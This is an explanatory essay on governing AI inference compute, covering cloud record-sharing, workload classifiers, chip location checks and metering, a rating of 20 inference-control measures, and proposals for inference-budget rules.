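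But each company sees only its own customers, and none sees the machines people run at home. The hardware paper cites a calculation from RAND, a US research organisation, about BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022 whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer could in theory have hidden that training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Splitting training this way would be a serious engineering problem because the jobs have to share their results, whereas splitting inference mostly requires opening more accounts.

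Cloud companies could find some operations split across providers by comparing records, for example if accounts at four providers share a payment card. Banks do something similar to detect money laundering. Ansari's *Beyond Training* draws this comparison and notes that the international rules on money laundering took thirty years to develop and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. Those rules depend on cooperation between countries, which cloud companies do not yet have on anything like that scale.

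Shared records can reveal sensitive information even when nobody reads a prompt. A pharmaceutical company, for example, may not want competitors or a foreign government to know that it has just tripled its computing. Cloud companies could keep the records themselves and hand them over only under a court order, but this would make it harder to spot an operation divided between several providers.

### Telling kinds of work apart

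A large training run tends to keep its chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of data between servers, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of requests. Classifiers can use such differences to tell training from inference without seeing the customer's data. Ansari's hardware paper reports that some classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory activity.

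That figure comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to fool them. It is also for detecting training, a different task from detecting harmful inference.

A classifier with 95% accuracy would still produce many false alarms if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It would catch nine or ten forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 500 lawful ones. Only about one flagged job in 50 would be forbidden, so the company would need another way to check before cutting anyone off.

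Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a model, because the model being trained spends much of its time generating answers. Even a perfect classifier would establish only that a customer was running a model, not whether the model was writing sales emails or scams.

Power use is even less specific to AI. BLOOM's training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1,300 of them would draw 1.8 megawatts, or 12 times as much. An electricity company could see that, but a film studio or a computer center running a weather model could draw the same amount. Ansari found no published study that measures how often other work is mistaken for AI training when power is monitored. If the H100s were split between 55 sites, each site would draw only about 34 kilowatts.

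### Location checks and limits built into chips

Governments could also require controls in the chips. One such control, a location check, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds.

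The owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow network can also delay a reply by accident, so officials should treat a late reply as a reason to investigate. But an owner who extracted the chip's key could reply from somewhere else. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen trusted servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which makes this one of the cheaper proposals.

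Location checks on chips would help against smuggling but do little to limit inference, because a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre can stay there and process requests from anywhere.

Ansari describes a meter built into the chip, in which up to 10,000 small security blocks count down an allowance of use. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop working until its owner obtained a new signed licence. A milder RAND proposal would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

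A meter counts operations for training and inference alike, and its count doesn't show whether they were used for medicine or for crime. To limit inference, officials would have to decide how much computing each owner should get. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's chips, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to object. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled would reduce that danger, but nobody has worked out the details.

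Limits on the connections between chips are even less suited to restricting inference. One US proposal would have restricted traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte a second. That could hamper a large training run, but a copy of K3 needs only eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or three H100 servers, which could form a small approved group. Separate copies do not need to communicate with each other.

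All these controls would take years to come into wide use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware controls and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers started now, enough chips would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034. Existing H100s would not have the new circuits, and their owners could keep using them for inference. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them.

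### The measures in *Beyond Training*

*Beyond Training*, a paper by the computer scientist Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 measures for controlling inference. The measures fall into three groups. Monitoring measures record what a system does, verification measures show that the records are trustworthy, and enforcement measures restrict what the system can do.

Ansari rates each measure mainly by whether a major provider already sells a product with the necessary technology. If one does, the measure is "currently deployable". A "near-term" measure needs two or three years of further work, one that "requires R&D" needs five to ten, and a "speculative" one exists only as an idea. The evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

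Fifteen of the 20 measures are rated as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative. A high rating means only that the basic technology is in use. For example, citation logging counts as deployable even though the model writes the citations and nobody has to check them. A second researcher re-rated seven of the measures and agreed exactly on five, which gives the ratings some support, but they remain judgments.

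Ansari gives no separate ratings for open-weight models and treats models on users' own machines as a gap in coverage. Whether a measure works for an open-weight model depends mainly on who runs the model. The last two columns of the table show how this applies to some of the measures.

| Measure | Readiness | If a serving company runs the model | If users run it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | Currently deployable | Works | Users can turn it off |
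| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Currently deployable | Works | There are no accounts |
| Filtering answers | Currently deployable | Works with a separate filter | Users can leave the filter out |
| Limiting or suspending customers | Currently deployable | Works | Nobody else can do it |
| Logging which experts a model uses | Near-term | Possible | Users can turn it off |
| Proving which model ran, with secure hardware | Near-term | Possible | Only if users want to prove it |
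| Mathematical proof that a model produced an answer | Requires R&D | Too slow for large models | Too slow, and voluntary |

Ansari's version of workload classification for inference is to log which experts a model uses. K3 sends each token through only a few of its 896 experts in most layers, and the pattern may differ between, say, computer code and a legal letter. A company serving the model could therefore learn something about a task without storing the text. But none of the four providers offers such logs to customers, and a scam email would probably use much the same experts as an honest one.

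Ansari also rates the measures against different opponents, and finds 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources who sends requests to someone else's service. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and 17 are plainly inadequate. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit even against such a government, arguing that it would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems doubtful for a published model, since a government with its own data centre can run as many copies as its chips allow.

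### Inference-aware rules at ICML 2026

Current compute thresholds do not account for how long a model reasons after training. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes three changes that could become technical annexes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The first measure is an inference budget declaration. A provider would state the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call, and auditors would check this against technical specifications and logs. The second is to test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, since a model that fails a task after 1,000 tokens of reasoning may succeed after 100,000. The third is to keep full records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see them on request.

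Caparelli Piochi admits that budget declarations work only where a provider controls the infrastructure, and for open-weight models recommends disclosure in the model card, the document that developers publish alongside a model. Disclosure could tell users how much reasoning the developer allowed during its safety tests, but it would not limit anyone, because someone with the weights can let the model reason for longer or ask it the same question a thousand times.

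Even for a hosted model, a limit on each call does not cap total use. The poster notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. At 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls use 50 million tokens, as many as Heelan's agent used to write its hardest QuickJS exploit. A provider would have to add up a customer's calls to notice use on this scale.

Testing at larger budgets is the most useful of the three proposals for open weights, because a developer can do it before publication. But users set their own budgets, so there is no maximum to test. A sensible developer would test with as much reasoning as a well-funded attacker could afford and report how quickly the model's abilities were still improving at that point.

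These proposals intrude on privacy more than counting chips does. A reasoning record can contain a patient's symptoms or a company's unreleased code. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Restricting the records to high-risk uses, as the poster proposes, limits the intrusion but misses anyone who does not declare a high-risk use.

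### The records that large operations leave

A very large operation is still hard to hide completely. Renting 1,300 H100s at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour costs about $2.8 million a month, and a bank or cloud company will usually have a record of the payment. Buying the chips instead means ordering more than 160 eight-chip servers and finding a building with enough electricity and cooling.

Splitting the operation across 55 accounts reduces each bill to about $52,000 a month, which many start-ups could plausibly spend. But the operator then needs 55 identities and payment methods, and has to avoid mistakes such as managing every account from the same internet address. Anthropic linked millions of suspected distillation requests to Chinese developers even though the requests came from thousands of fake accounts. But Anthropic could read the requests, while a company that only rents out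 machines would have to rely on payments, login records and traffic.

Investigators can also start from a reported crime rather than from the compute. If a hospital reports an intrusion, they may be able to trace the connection to a data centre, ask who was renting the machine, and look for other accounts with the same owner. False alarms are much less of a problem here because investigators already know that a crime has happened. Identity checks and billing records are useful for this even if they never identify a harmful operation on their own, and keeping them for investigators is less intrusive than trying to classify everybody's work in advance.

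Tracing takes time, though. Investigators have several chances to find an operation that runs for months, but a five-day fraud may be over before the first victim complains. Tracing also requires the cloud company to be in a country that will cooperate.

A government that runs agents in its own data centre also controls the accounts, electricity meters and police that would be used to enforce a limit. Other countries might estimate the data centre's power use from the heat it gives off, but they could not tell whether its chips were being used to break into foreign networks or to forecast the weather.
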